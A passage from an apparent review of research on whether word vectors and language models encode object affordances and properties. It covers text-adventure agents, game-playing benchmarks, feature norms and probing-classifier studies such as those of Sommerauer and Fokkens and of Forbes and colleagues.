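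The random control rules out the possibility that any 30 verbs would do, but it is a weak baseline. Each of the thousand verbs has a 3% chance of being on the list in a given epoch, so the agent has it in about three of 100 epochs. A stronger baseline would be a fixed list of 30 verbs that suit physical objects in general, used for every noun. The affordance vector favours verbs that resemble the canonical ones whatever the noun is, so part of the gain may come from dropping verbs like "continue" and "remain" rather than from matching "climb" to "staircase". Fulda and colleagues did not separate these two effects. Their ConceptNet result is also hard to interpret, because they did not use the database's relations for what people do with an object.

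A further experiment dropped the thousand-verb limit and let the agent take the 15 nearest verbs from the whole vocabulary. Its exploratory commands included "open window", "climb staircase", "decorate glass", "weld glass" and "generate quantity". An agent using the 200 most common verbs produced "discuss glass", "result window" and "end house". The first agent's commands are clearly better, but most would still fail in a game. It tried to act on "quantity" because the tagger accepts any noun, even one that doesn't name a thing.

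Many of the 32 scoreless games needed something neither agent could produce. Some required commands with prepositions, such as "give dagger to wizard". Others gave points only after a long and unusual sequence of actions. In others, the player had to work out what to call an object. For example, a game might mention "something shiny" at the bottom of a lake and require the command "get shiny object". A rough check found no game in which the agents failed because the essential verb was missing from the thousand verbs.

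These results support the claim that word vectors can supply a better shortlist than the alternatives Fulda and colleagues tried. They are weaker evidence about what the vectors represent, because the researchers picked the canonical pairs, set the length of the list and wrote out by hand the verbs that games need most. The Q-learning also makes no use of word meaning. It treats "open window" and "weld glass" as arbitrary labels and values them differently only after one of them earns a point, and it treats a scene with one word changed as a completely new state. The agent keeps no record of what it is carrying, so it cannot learn that unlocking a door requires having the key.

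### Other sources of a shortlist

Later researchers mostly worked with two platforms that give agents a standard way to play. Microsoft's TextWorld generates simple games. The user sets the number of rooms and objects and picks a goal, such as cooking a meal or finding a treasure. Jericho connects agents to more than 30 existing text adventures written for human players, including Zork. These games are harder, and their descriptions mention many things that don't affect play.

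Both platforms can also give the agent a list of admissible commands, which are the commands the game will accept at that moment. This turns a parser game, where the agent must write its own commands, into a choice from a short list. *PriorZero* (2026), which combines a language model with a learned model of the game, uses action sets of 12 for the game Detective and 55 for Zork I. An agent with such a list no longer needs to know what objects afford, because the list already leaves out commands the game would reject.

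Gelhausen and colleagues used these lists to evaluate commands generated from ConceptNet. Their program finds the objects in the scene description and the player's inventory, then looks each one up under two relations, "ReceivesAction" and "UsedFor". The entry that a door receives the action "opened" becomes "open door", and the entry that a knife is used for slicing a tomato becomes "slice tomato with knife" if both objects are present. The program follows a walkthrough and compares its commands with the admissible ones at each new location.

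Across 37 Jericho games, the program generated 12,949 commands, of which 52 (0.4%) were admissible. In 333 TextWorld games, 330 of 5,143 commands (6.4%) were admissible. TextWorld supplies a list of the objects in play, whereas in Jericho the program had to pick nouns out of the prose, and it treated a boat in a painting as a real boat.

The database also lacks obvious actions. Its contributors recorded that a knife can divide pills and "free one's soul", but not that a person can pick it up. When Gelhausen and colleagues added the verb "take" themselves for every object in the Jericho games, they got 4,794 more commands and 97 more matches. About 2% of the new commands were right, five times the database's rate. This makes the six hand-written verbs in the 2017 agent look more important. Games constantly require actions that people find too ordinary to mention, and a method that learns from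 what people write down is likely to miss them.

A game's list of accepted commands is a strict standard, because parsers reject many sensible commands ("shut door" where the game accepts only "close door"). The researchers therefore asked a volunteer to sort the commands from three Jericho games. Between 59% and 72% were at least valid in general, but only 15% to 19% suited the scene. A typical unsuitable command was "open window" when the window was only mentioned in conversation. The difference between the two figures reflects the difference between an object's customary uses and its affordances in Gibson's sense, which depend on the situation. ConceptNet, like a static word vector, represents only customary uses.

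An agent can also learn from the game which commands to ignore. *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018) describes an agent for Zork that receives points and, after each command, an elimination signal showing whether that command can be ruled out. One neural network learns the value of commands, and a second uses the signal to learn which commands to remove in each state. The signal comes immediately, while the reward for a good command may be many steps away, so the agent can learn which commands are useless sooner than it learns which are best. However, it has to try bad commands before it can rule them out, because it starts with no knowledge of what objects such as doors are for.

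In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained a language model called CALM on records of people playing text games, so that it proposes a short list of commands based on what has happened so far. A second component learns from the game score which of these commands to prefer. On Jericho games that were not in CALM's training data, the combination raised the average score by 69% over the previous best agent. On half of those games, it matched or beat agents that were given the true list of admissible commands.

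CALM's proposals depend on the history of play, so it can in principle suggest "unlock door" after the player finds a key, whereas a word vector for "door" stays the same. However, CALM's training data mix what is possible with what is useful, because people type commands that seem likely to help. Gelhausen and colleagues stress this distinction between what a player could do with an object and what would help to solve the game. The mixture helps CALM win games but makes its success less informative about affordances alone.

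### Playing with the meaning removed

If agents score well because they understand words, they should do badly when the words are made meaningless. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested this on 12 Jericho games in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*. Their agent, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), uses neural networks to turn the scene description and each admissible command into vectors, then estimates the command's value from them. Similar texts normally get similar vectors, so what the agent learns about one scene can carry over to similar scenes.

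In the version without meaning, a hash function turned each text into a number, which seeded a random generator that produced a vector. The agent could still tell whether it had seen exactly the same text before, but it could not tell that "open window" was similar to "open door", because changing a single word gave an unrelated vector.

The agent's average final score, as a share of each game's maximum, was 25% with hashed text and 21% with real text. Hashing lowered its score on only one game, Zork I, from 39.4 points to 35.5. On Pentari, hashing almost doubled its score, from 26.5 to 51.9. When the researchers added randomness to the games, both versions scored around 17%.

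In a third version, the agent saw real commands but only the name of its location, and its average final score fell to 12%. It found high scores nearly as often as the other versions but could not return to them reliably. The agent therefore needed enough detail to tell situations apart, even if that detail was meaningless.

Yao and colleagues blame the experimental set-up. The agent was trained and tested on the same game, so it could memorise which commands earned points. It also chose from the list of admissible commands, so it did not need to know, for example, that windows can be opened. Under those conditions, a high score is not evidence that an agent uses word meaning. The 2017 agent's states were also hashes, so the same caution applies to it. But word vectors determined which commands that agent could try, and the control with random verbs shows that this choice mattered.

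The meaning of the text became more useful when the agent moved to a new game. The researchers trained one version on Zork I with an extra task, which was to predict a command from the scenes before and after it. They then froze its text encoder and retrained the rest of the agent on Zork III for 10,000 steps. This agent scored about 1 point out of 7, compared with about 0.3 for the one using hashed text and about 0.4 for agents trained only on Zork III for ten times as long. The ordinary DRRN encoder also read real words but transferred worse than the hashes did, so the encoder had to learn something from the words that held in both games.

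Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, found that hashes can supplement a text encoder but not replace it. They gave DRRN an extra hash that recorded the agent's location and how each room had looked on its last visit, which in effect tracks where the agent saw objects such as the lantern. On six games, this raised the average score from 28% to 36%. When they removed the text encoder and left only hashes, the average fell to 21%, and the score on Zork I dropped from 51.2 to 4.1.

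This result seems to contradict the 2021 one because the two studies used different kinds of hash. In 2021, the researchers hashed the latest reply, the inventory and the room description separately, so two situations with the same inventory still shared the inventory's hash. Hashing the whole state removes that overlap, and the agent has to learn every situation from scratch. Gu and colleagues conclude that language matters because it lets an agent treat similar situations alike. Their result does not show that the agent knew what objects are for, since its encoder could have produced the same improvement by matching descriptions that share most of their words.

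### Language models as players

A large language model can propose commands in a game it has never trained on, without a list of admissible commands. Epoch AI's page on the *BALROG* benchmark describes tests, including three TextWorld tasks, that still give the model a description of the valid actions. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to come up with commands itself. The model plays 25 classic Infocom adventures, with the full game history in view and up to 500 steps to finish each one. Progress is the share of a game's necessary milestones that the model reaches.

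None of the 22 models in the 2025 results finished a game unaided. GPT-5 got furthest, at 37.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 33.9%, and the weakest model reached 4.8%. With Infocom's hint booklets in the prompt, GPT-5 reached 70.0% and finished five games. Extra steps helped less, as GPT-5 reached only 41.2% with 800 steps and no hints.

According to one hint for Zork I, the player can turn a bolt on a dam's control panel, but only with a wrench and after activating the panel. This affordance depends on the situation, and such facts may account for part of the gain from the booklets. The booklets also include plans and locations, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain comes from affordances.

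Hugging Face's post on the benchmark, *TextQuests* (2025), describes failures that have little to do with the ordinary uses of things. Models treated objects as picked up when they had not been, and went round in circles. Most could not get back down a cliff in Wishbringer, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used to climb it. All the leading models struggled in Zork I's maze.

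Those models are now more than a year old. Wizwand's *Text Adventure Game Playing on Jericho*, an online collection of benchmark results, lists newer Jericho scores for May 2026. An agent called APEX ranks first, and the table shows its scores alongside those of the 2021 agent.

| Game | Maximum | DRRN, real text (2021) | DRRN, hashed text (2021) | APEX (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 350 | 39.4 | 35.5 | 73 |
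| Zork III | 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Detective | 360 | 290 | 290 | 322 |
| Deephome | 300 | 57 | 58 | 103.4 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 58.8 |
| Balances | 51 | 10 | 10 | 23 |
| Pentari | 70 | 26.5 | 51.9 | 46 |

APEX scores higher on every game except Pentari, where an agent that could not read still does better. The conditions differed, so the table is only a rough guide to progress. DRRN practised each game for 100,000 steps on eight copies at once.

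General knowledge of objects is not always enough to choose the right action in a game. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a language model a memory of earlier attempts, which corrects its choices without retraining it. At a cliff in Zork III, the model's first choice was "climb down". People can climb down cliffs, but this one is fatal without a rope, and the memory showed that the player has to type "tie rope to railing" first. In a game set in a library, the model tended to examine the desk when it should have given its ID to the attendant.

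*Meta-TTL* (2026) describes a language model that played Balances six times, with its instructions revised after each attempt. In the first attempt, it copied a spell that makes an animal sprout wings. The revised instructions included casting the spell on a nearby horse and then trying "ride horse", or "mount horse" if that failed. The horse carried the player over a chasm, and the score rose from 10 to 15, then to 25 by the sixth attempt. "Ride horse" is one of the fifteen canonical pairs from 2017, so the 2017 method could easily have proposed it, but that method could not have inferred that the horse could cross the chasm after the spell.

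Old games have a further drawback as tests, because the models may have read the solutions. *Playing With AI* (2026), which put chat models through 40 runs of Zork I, acknowledges that their training data could include walkthroughs. A new game avoids this problem. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes its author's own ten-room dungeon, in which the player has to find a crank handle, carry it to a mechanism in another room and rotate a chamber to open new passages. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to escape. According to an earlier post on the same game, *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, the program it played inside provides a map, a set of hypotheses and a diagram of causes and effects, all of which the model can update as it plays. These notes helped the model remember the dungeon, but it still had to discover what the crank would do.

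## Predicting object properties from static word vectors

What people can do with an object depends largely on its properties. A cup can hold tea because it is hollow and watertight, and a knife can cut bread because its blade is rigid and sharp. People can also use properties to infer uses that are seldom written about. For example, they can tell from a cup's shape and size that it could trap a spider. A program could make similar inferences from word vectors if they contained enough information about properties.

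Vector arithmetic is a poor way to find out whether static word vectors encode object properties. The affordance vector favours any verb related to the noun, and semantic projection depends on choosing good pairs of opposite words. A probe needs only nouns labelled as having or lacking the property, so its result depends heavily on those labels, especially on which nouns count as lacking it.

### Feature norms and missing labels

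Most researchers take their labels from feature norms, which are lists of the properties people attribute to everyday objects. Psychologists collect them to study how people organise concepts. The most widely used set, published by Ken McRae and colleagues in 2005, covers 541 living and nonliving things. Thirty people listed features for each one, and the set includes every feature that at least five of them named. For "car", 18 people wrote that it has four wheels, 11 that it is expensive and nine that it is fast.

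*The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) describes a larger set of 638 things. Participants saw a word, chose "is", "has", "does", "made of" or a blank from a menu, and completed the phrase. They had to give at least five features. The researchers merged wordings with the same meaning, such as "made of cloth" and "made of fabric", and split compound answers, so that "has a long neck" also counted as "has a neck". They kept every feature that at least two of the 30 people had named.

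People leave out what seems too obvious to mention. In a partly processed list for "turtle", 23 people mention the shell and 18 mention swimming, but only three write that a turtle eats and three that it moves. The five-person rule would remove both eating and moving, and a researcher who treats every unlisted feature as false would then wrongly label both as false for turtles.

Training on such labels teaches the classifier to separate turtles from other things that eat, and testing on them counts a correct "yes" for the turtle as an error. Affordances are especially prone to this problem, as the missing verb "take" in ConceptNet showed.

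*Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) adds that norms favour attributes that are easy to put into words. It filled in the missing labels synthetically for 1,854 concepts. Forbes and colleagues had people re-annotate the McRae norms, which produced what *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) calls genuine positive and negative examples.

The original McRae counts are still used. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses them to estimate how strongly people prefer one of two competing features for a given object. Most objects have a count for only one of the two, so the formula needs a small added constant, and the human scores cluster near 0 and 1. Language models' scores are spread more evenly. Some of that difference probably comes from how people list features, since someone who has written down one feature has no reason to add the competing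 one.

### Categories, appearance and use

Rubinstein and colleagues (2015) compared category membership, such as being an animal, with attributes, such as being yellow. Lucy and Gauthier (2017) report in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?* that Rubinstein's team found word vectors predict category membership especially well. This fits how the vectors are learned. Animals share many contexts, so their vectors lie close together, whereas yellow things such as lemons, canaries and raincoats share fewer.

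Lucy and Gauthier asked whether vectors also lack perceptual information, meaning what people learn by looking, touching, tasting or listening. They formed their hypothesis on the McRae norms and tested it on 597 nouns from the CSLB norms. They trained a separate logistic regression for each of the 775 features that applied to at least five nouns. To keep the classifiers from memorising such small groups, they penalised large weights. They set the strength of the penalty for each feature by leaving out one noun at a time and maximising

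mean log P(yes), over nouns with the feature + mean log P(no), over nouns without it

Taking the two means separately keeps the many nouns without the feature from outweighing the few that have it.

They then calculated an F1 score for each feature and compared the median for perceptual features with the median for features about category or function. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for how many percentage points higher the second median was.

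| Vectors | Words of training text | Advantage of category and function |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web pages | 840 billion | 7.7 to 24.0 |
| word2vec, news | 100 billion | 7.1 to 20.6 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 6 billion | −1.3 to 15.7 |

The third interval includes zero, and with those vectors the functional features scored far below the perceptual ones. Functional features therefore do not score higher with all word vectors. The third set was trained on the least text, which may mean that it takes many sentences to learn how objects are used, but the three sets also differ in the kind of text and the learning method.

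Scores for individual features also varied widely around the averages. With the web-page vectors, "does chop" and "is eaten" were among the functional features that scored above 50%, while "is carried" and "is roasted" scored below it. Lucy and Gauthier point out that the functional category mixes what a thing does, such as diving, with what people do to it, such as hitting it. Only the second kind is an affordance for a person, and they did not score it separately.

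Among visual features, classifiers predicted "has whiskers" well and "is curved" badly. Whiskers are found in a few categories of animal, so a classifier can predict them from the category. Curved things have little else in common. This is a problem for predicting affordances, because properties such as being curved or solid, which both scored below 50%, affect what a person can do with an object of any category.

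Features that were hard to predict from word2vec vectors also tended to be hard to predict from GloVe vectors (the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83). Lucy and Gauthier suggest that learning from text may miss the same information whichever method is used, or that the norms may lack labels that both classifiers needed. They could not tell from these data which explanation was right.

### Dangerous things or just weapons

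Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, addressed the labels directly. They also asked whether a classifier that seems to predict a property has only learned to recognize a category whose members usually have it. Most of the things their data lists as dangerous are weapons or predators, so a classifier could score well by detecting weapons.

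The researchers started from CSLB features that applied to at least 20 nouns and added labels by logical implication. Every bird is an animal, so "falcon" became a positive example of "is an animal", although the norms list it only as a bird. Food almost never has wheels, so foods became negative examples of "has wheels". They checked the results by hand.

This made the labels more accurate but too easy to predict. If all the examples without wheels are foods, plants and animals, a classifier only has to distinguish vehicles from food and living things. A useful negative example is something like a sled, which has no wheels but is mentioned in similar sentences to a car.

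To find such cases, Sommerauer and Fokkens collected words that their first classifiers had wrongly labelled "yes", words close to the average vector of the positive examples, and words close to hand-picked seeds. For wheels, the seeds were "car", "sledge" and "ship". Crowd workers then judged whether the property applied to each word, choosing from "yes", "mostly", "possibly" and "no". Words judged "yes" or "mostly" became positive examples, and those judged "no" became negative ones. The researchers dropped words judged "possibly" and checked disagreements themselves.

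They compared the classifiers with a simpler method that can use only overall similarity. It averages the vectors of the known positive examples and labels the few hundred words nearest that average "yes". If a property merely follows a category, both methods should do well. If the property cuts across categories but text still contains evidence of it, only the classifiers should succeed. If text contains no such evidence, both should fail. Each word was left out of training when it was tested.

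The next table gives the F1 scores. The rows marked "crowd" use only the words that crowd workers judged, which are better balanced across categories. The "always yes" column gives the score for labeling every word "yes", calculated from the numbers of positive and negative examples.

| Property | Positive / negative | Always yes | Nearest words | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
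| used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95–0.96 |
| dangerous (crowd) | 131 / 84 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| kills (crowd) | 67 / 49 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 |
| made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.52–0.54 |

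Sommerauer and Fokkens conclude that word vectors tend to capture function and interaction well and colour badly. The clearest example for function is the property of being used in cooking. Its positive examples include both foods and utensils, so overall vector similarity predicts it poorly, but the classifiers are nearly perfect. Their score may be inflated, because many of the negative examples came from logical implication.

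The contrast between danger and colour weakens when the F1 scores are compared with those of a rule that always answers "yes". The F1 of 0.86 for "dangerous" is only 0.10 above that rule, because most of the examples are dangerous, while the neural network's 0.64 for "yellow" is 0.23 above it. By this measure, the predictions for "yellow" are no worse than those for "dangerous", although 24 yellow things are too few for a firm comparison.

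The results for individual words are more persuasive. The classifiers correctly labelled "unicycle" and "ambulance" as having wheels, and "sled" and "skidoo" as not having them. The neural network labelled "imitation pistol" as not dangerous, although its vector must be close to those of real pistols. It also labelled "rhinoceros" as dangerous and "zebra" as not, and all the classifiers labelled "cocaine" as dangerous even though its vector is far from the average for dangerous things. A classifier that had learned only to recognise weapons would have got all of these wrong except "zebra". The neural network may instead have learned which words occur in writing about harm, which is still an association between words, though a more useful one.

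The classifiers did much better on "made of wood" and "black" than Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted. They attribute this to their choice of examples. Many of the things not made of wood were animals and food, and many of the black things were animals, so the classifiers could succeed by recognizing these categories rather than the properties themselves. Neither property had enough crowd judgments for a balanced test.

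The classifiers failed in a different way on words with two senses, such as "chicken" and "rabbit", which name both animals and foods. The researchers expected a classifier to find both properties in one vector. They trained classifiers on unambiguous words and tested them on a set that included ambiguous ones. The animal classifier had an F1 of 0.88, but the food classifier had an F1 of 0.36 because the classifiers assigned each word to its dominant sense. A program relying on the food classifier would miss that people can eat many of these animals.

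### Why text favours use over weight

In an earlier experiment with the unchecked CSLB labels, Sommerauer and Fokkens tested many more features, including several related to affordances. A few are listed here with their F1 scores. "Similarity" is the average cosine between the vectors of the nouns that have the feature.

| Feature | Similarity | Nearest words | Logistic regression | Neural network |
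|---|---|---|---|---|
| is heavy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| made of glass | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.28 |
| has a handle | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| has a blade | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| is worn | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| is eaten | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| is played | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The classifiers predicted typical uses far better than weight or material. They also did badly on "is hard", scoring no higher than 0.26, although Lucy and Gauthier reported a score above 0.50 using different vectors. Lucy and Gauthier describe leaving nouns out when setting the regularization penalty, but not when calculating the F1 score, so their scores may partly reflect how well the classifiers fitted nouns they were trained on.

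To explain the pattern, Sommerauer and Fokkens argue that a property that affects how a thing interacts with the world also affects the words people write around it. Things with wheels roll and appear on streets, and people put on, take off and button the things they wear. An object's colour usually doesn't affect what happens to it, so the only evidence may be the colour word itself, which writers often leave out. The same reasoning applies to weight and texture, since writers have little reason to mention that an anvil is heavy or a brick is rough.

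*Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes a similar pattern across earlier research, in which vectors learned from text capture much of a word's functional and encyclopaedic meaning but tend to miss its more obvious or concrete aspects.

Another cause of the gap is that the things sharing a feature are more alike for some features than for others. Things that people play are mostly musical instruments, whose vectors are close together, while heavy things have little in common. Across the features in this experiment, the average similarity of the nouns with a feature had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the logistic regression's score on that feature and 0.59 with the neural network's. Comparing features with about the same average similarity removes some of this effect. The average is 0.21 for dangerous things and 0.20 for black things, yet the neural network scored 0.59 on "is dangerous"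 and 0.24 on "is black".

Missing labels may explain some of the remaining gap, if people mention that an object is heavy less consistently than they mention that it is worn. *COMPS* (2022), which tested 22 language models using property norms with better coverage, found only a small gap between perceptual and other properties. This result suggests that earlier research may have underestimated how much property knowledge both language models and word vectors contain.

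### Predicting ratings of experience

Ratings avoid the problem of unmentioned properties, because people must rate every attribute. In 2016, the neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues asked people to rate 535 words from 0 to 6 on 65 attributes, chosen to match kinds of information that the brain processes separately. The attributes include texture, weight, temperature, taste and use of the upper limbs, as well as social and emotional ones.

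Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, predicted these ratings from word vectors. He trained a linear map and a small neural network on all the words but one, predicted the ratings of the remaining word, and repeated this for every word. He calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings for each attribute. The best combination, the neural network with skip-gram vectors, averaged 0.634. Correlations generally exceeded 0.7 for attributes related to causes, thinking, social life and attention, and tended to be lower for those related to the senses, movement, space and time.

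Texture was an exception. Utsumi could predict it, along with shape, pattern and sound, about as accurately as the abstract attributes. However, the ratings measure how important an attribute is to a word, which Utsumi names as a limitation, so text may still be a poor source of information about texture. Lemons and tomatoes could both get a high rating for colour because each has a characteristic colour, and silk and sandpaper could both get a high rating for texture. A vector that predicts the rating may therefore encode that texture matters without indicating whether the surface is smooth enough to slip through someone's fingers.

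Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, repeated the exercise with more kinds of vector and a linear method. They found much the same ordering, with thinking, causes, social life and taste predicted best. The average correlation per attribute was 0.74 for ordinary skip-gram vectors and 0.77 for skip-gram vectors trained on grammatical relations, such as which noun is the object of which verb. BERT vectors averaged over 1,000 sentences per word also reached 0.77. These averaged vectors did not contain noticeably different kinds of information from static vectors. The researchers suggest that the real advantage of models like BERT is that they represent how a word's meaning changes with context.

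They also used the predicted ratings to interpret other classifiers. For a classifier that identifies verbs of cutting and carving, the five most important attributes were practice (a motor attribute), touch, upper limb, vision and shape. The vectors for these verbs therefore contain some information that connects cutting with hands and shape, although nobody labelled the verbs that way.

*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim et al., 2025) questions how much such results can show. The study predicted norms from the fixed vectors in BERT's input layer. For the McRae norms, it compared the ten highest-ranked features for each noun with the real ones. The F1 was 0.25, while the same number of randomly chosen features per noun scored 0.10. Predicting the norms from the norms themselves scored only 0.27, because the method compresses its input and because 67% of the McRae features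 are each listed for only one noun. A low score on such data therefore does not show that the vectors lack the information.

In another test, they replaced each noun's category features with random ones, so that a raven might be a fruit and a building. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They take this as a sign that the score is insensitive to meaning. However, a raven has only three category features in the norms, and the average noun has about 13 features in total, so most of the labels were still correct.

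Their result for the Binder ratings is harder to dismiss. They replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the attribute's name, which is unrelated to meaning. The correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings. Such a high correlation can arise when some attributes rank high for nearly every word, because a method that has learned only the typical order of attributes will score well. In a control by Chersoni and colleagues that illustrates this effect, random vectors had a correlation of 0.20 across attributes within each word, but −0.01 across words on a single attribute. The single-attribute correlations that Chersoni and colleagues and Utsumi report are therefore less open to this objection.

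Herasimchyk and colleagues separated the real ratings from the length differences more clearly by checking whether each word's predicted ratings had the right neighbours. On average, 56% of the ten nearest words were correct with the real ratings and 30% with the length differences. They conclude that the method detects similarity between whole words and cannot show that a vector contains any particular property. That criticism applies less to Sommerauer and Fokkens's sled example, because a sled resembles a car in most respects but differs in the property being tested.

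## Linking objects, properties and actions in ELMo, BERT and later models

People infer an object's properties from the actions done with it, and the possible actions from its properties, even for objects they have never read about. For example, if they see someone pour coffee into an unfamiliar object, they can infer that it holds liquid, and if they see someone plug it in, they can infer that it uses electricity.

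Forbes and colleagues tested whether the vectors in language models support such inferences. They compared static vectors with those from BERT and ELMo, two models from 2018. ELMo reads each sentence forwards and backwards and gives a word a different vector in each context.

### Three kinds of pair

In every test, a classifier predicts whether two items are compatible. The items can be an object and a property ("accordion" and "squishy"), an object and an action ("boots" and "lace up"), or an action and a property ("pour into" and "holds liquid").

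The researchers built two datasets. The abstract set pairs 514 object names with 50 properties, 43 of them from the McRae feature norms. The researchers preferred properties that apply to a moderate range of things, such as making noise, over narrow ones such as being played by blowing. Three people answered a question like "Is an accordion usually shiny?" for each of the 25,700 pairs, which supplied the labels missing from the norms. A label was kept only if at least two of the three agreed.

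The situated set uses photographs, so the labels can depend on the particular object. It contains 1,024 objects from 220 photographs, in 80 categories such as "bottle" and "horse". Annotators judged all 50 properties for each object. The affordances are the three verbs that annotators chose most often from a list of 504, and the negative examples are three random verbs. The researchers used 64 categories for training and the other 16 for testing.

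The researchers connected actions to properties through the photographed objects, rather than labelling compatible pairs directly. For example, if people lace up and kick off boots, the classifier has to predict the boots' properties from those verbs without seeing the word "boots".

ELMo and BERT need sentences, so the researchers generated one for each pair, such as "An accordion is squishy." ELMo supplied its final-layer vectors for the two words. BERT supplied a single vector, read from a marker at the start of the sentence that serves as a summary of it. For GloVe, the program joined the two static vectors end to end. The classifier then computed

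ŷ = σ(W₂ a(W₁ r + b₁) + b₂)

Here r is the resulting list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and a is a nonlinear function. Training reduced the squared difference between ŷ and the label and penalized large weights.

The nonlinear step is important when the input is two joined vectors. Logistic regression would add a score for the object to a score for the property, so replacing "hammer" with "pillow" would change the total score by the same amount whether the property was "squishy" or "heavy".

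### Fixed vectors and a retrained BERT

In the first version of the study, Forbes and colleagues kept BERT fixed and trained only the classifier. They later retrained all of BERT together with the classifier. The table below includes both results. The first four score columns show micro F1, and the last two show macro F1 for action-property pairs.

| Method | Object and property, abstract | Object and property, situated | Object and action | Action and property | Macro, by action | Macro, by property |
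|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Majority | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| ELMo, fixed | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| BERT, fixed | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| BERT, retrained | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Human expert | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

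Fixed BERT scored slightly below GloVe on all four tasks. After retraining, it scored highest of the models on every task, but ELMo's results are better evidence about activations because ELMo stayed fixed throughout. ELMo's small lead over GloVe was statistically significant for objects and properties but not for actions and properties. Fixed BERT might have done better if the researchers had used its vectors for the two words, as they did with ELMo, instead of its summary vector for the sentence.

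The scores for objects and actions are less impressive when compared with the majority baseline, which ignores the object and predicts whichever label the verb usually had in training. This baseline scores 0.82, higher than the human expert. It can score this high because the positive examples are verbs that people chose, while the negative examples are random verbs, including "baptize" and "stampede", which suit almost no object. Retrained BERT scores 0.88, only 0.06 above the baseline, and its lead over GloVe was not statistically significant.

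Some of the random verbs are also possible actions, so a correct "yes" can count as an error. Forbes and colleagues attribute the high scores to the many sentences in the models' training text that pair objects with likely verbs. That is plausible, but the baseline suggests that a classifier can achieve most of the score by learning which verbs people tend to choose.

### How far behind people was BERT?

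On actions and properties, retrained BERT is far behind the expert in macro F1 (0.36 against 0.65 by action, and 0.25 against 0.67 by property) but close in micro F1 (0.37 against 0.40).

The expert judged only 50 items per task, which makes the macro scores hard to trust. With 50 properties, that is about one item per property, so many of the scores in the average rest on a single answer. The micro score pools the answers, but it still rests on few true cases. The coin-flip baseline gives an estimate of how many. A coin answers "yes" to half of the items, so if a share p of all items is true, its precision is p, its recall is 0.5, and

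F1 = p / (p + 0.5)

The coin's F1 of 0.23 implies that p is about 0.15, so a random sample of 50 items would contain seven or eight true cases. If there were seven, and the expert answered "yes" eight times and was right three times, the expert's F1 would be 0.40. If four of those eight answers were right, it would be 0.53. The sample is too small to show whether the expert was much better than BERT.

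The task is also ambiguous for people. The 16 test categories include bowls, trucks and horses, all of which people wash. Someone who sees only "wash" and "requires gasoline" can't tell whether the object being washed is a truck. A low score may therefore result from a verb that applies to many different objects, and not only from a failure to connect actions with properties.

BERT had trouble learning the task. Forbes and colleagues trained it on actions and properties for only one pass through the data because its F1 score fell to zero on the second pass and stayed there, according to the notes published with their code.

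The researchers then looked at which properties retrained BERT could infer from actions. Most properties had an F1 close to 1 or 0, and the researchers suggest that many actions depend on only a few properties. However, the test covers only 16 categories, four of them animals, so a property that applies to one or two categories can easily score 1 or 0.

Accuracy was highest for functional properties, such as being used for cooking, and lower and less consistent for perceptual properties, such as being smooth. Encyclopaedic properties, such as needing petrol, and common-sense ones, such as coming in pairs, fell in between. This matches the pattern in static vectors, but some functional properties do little more than reword the action. Getting from "eat" to "is edible" takes no knowledge of physics, whereas getting from "squeeze" to "is squishy" requires some idea of how the material behaves.

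### Noun properties in BERT

A model can hardly infer actions from properties that its vectors don't contain. *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code* (Da and Kasai, 2019) reported much better results for BERT than the first version of the Forbes study did. Da and Kasai turned objects and features from the CSLB norms into sentences such as "A shirt is made of cotton" and "A balloon deflates". For each feature, they trained a logistic classifier on BERT's vectors for these sentences, leaving out one object at a time for testing.

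The median F1 across features was 0.83 for BERT and 0.46 for GloVe. BERT's medians by type were 0.83 for visual features, 0.80 for other perceptual features, 0.78 for functional features and 1.00 for categories such as "is a boat". Functional features had scored higher than visual ones with some static vectors, but not with BERT.

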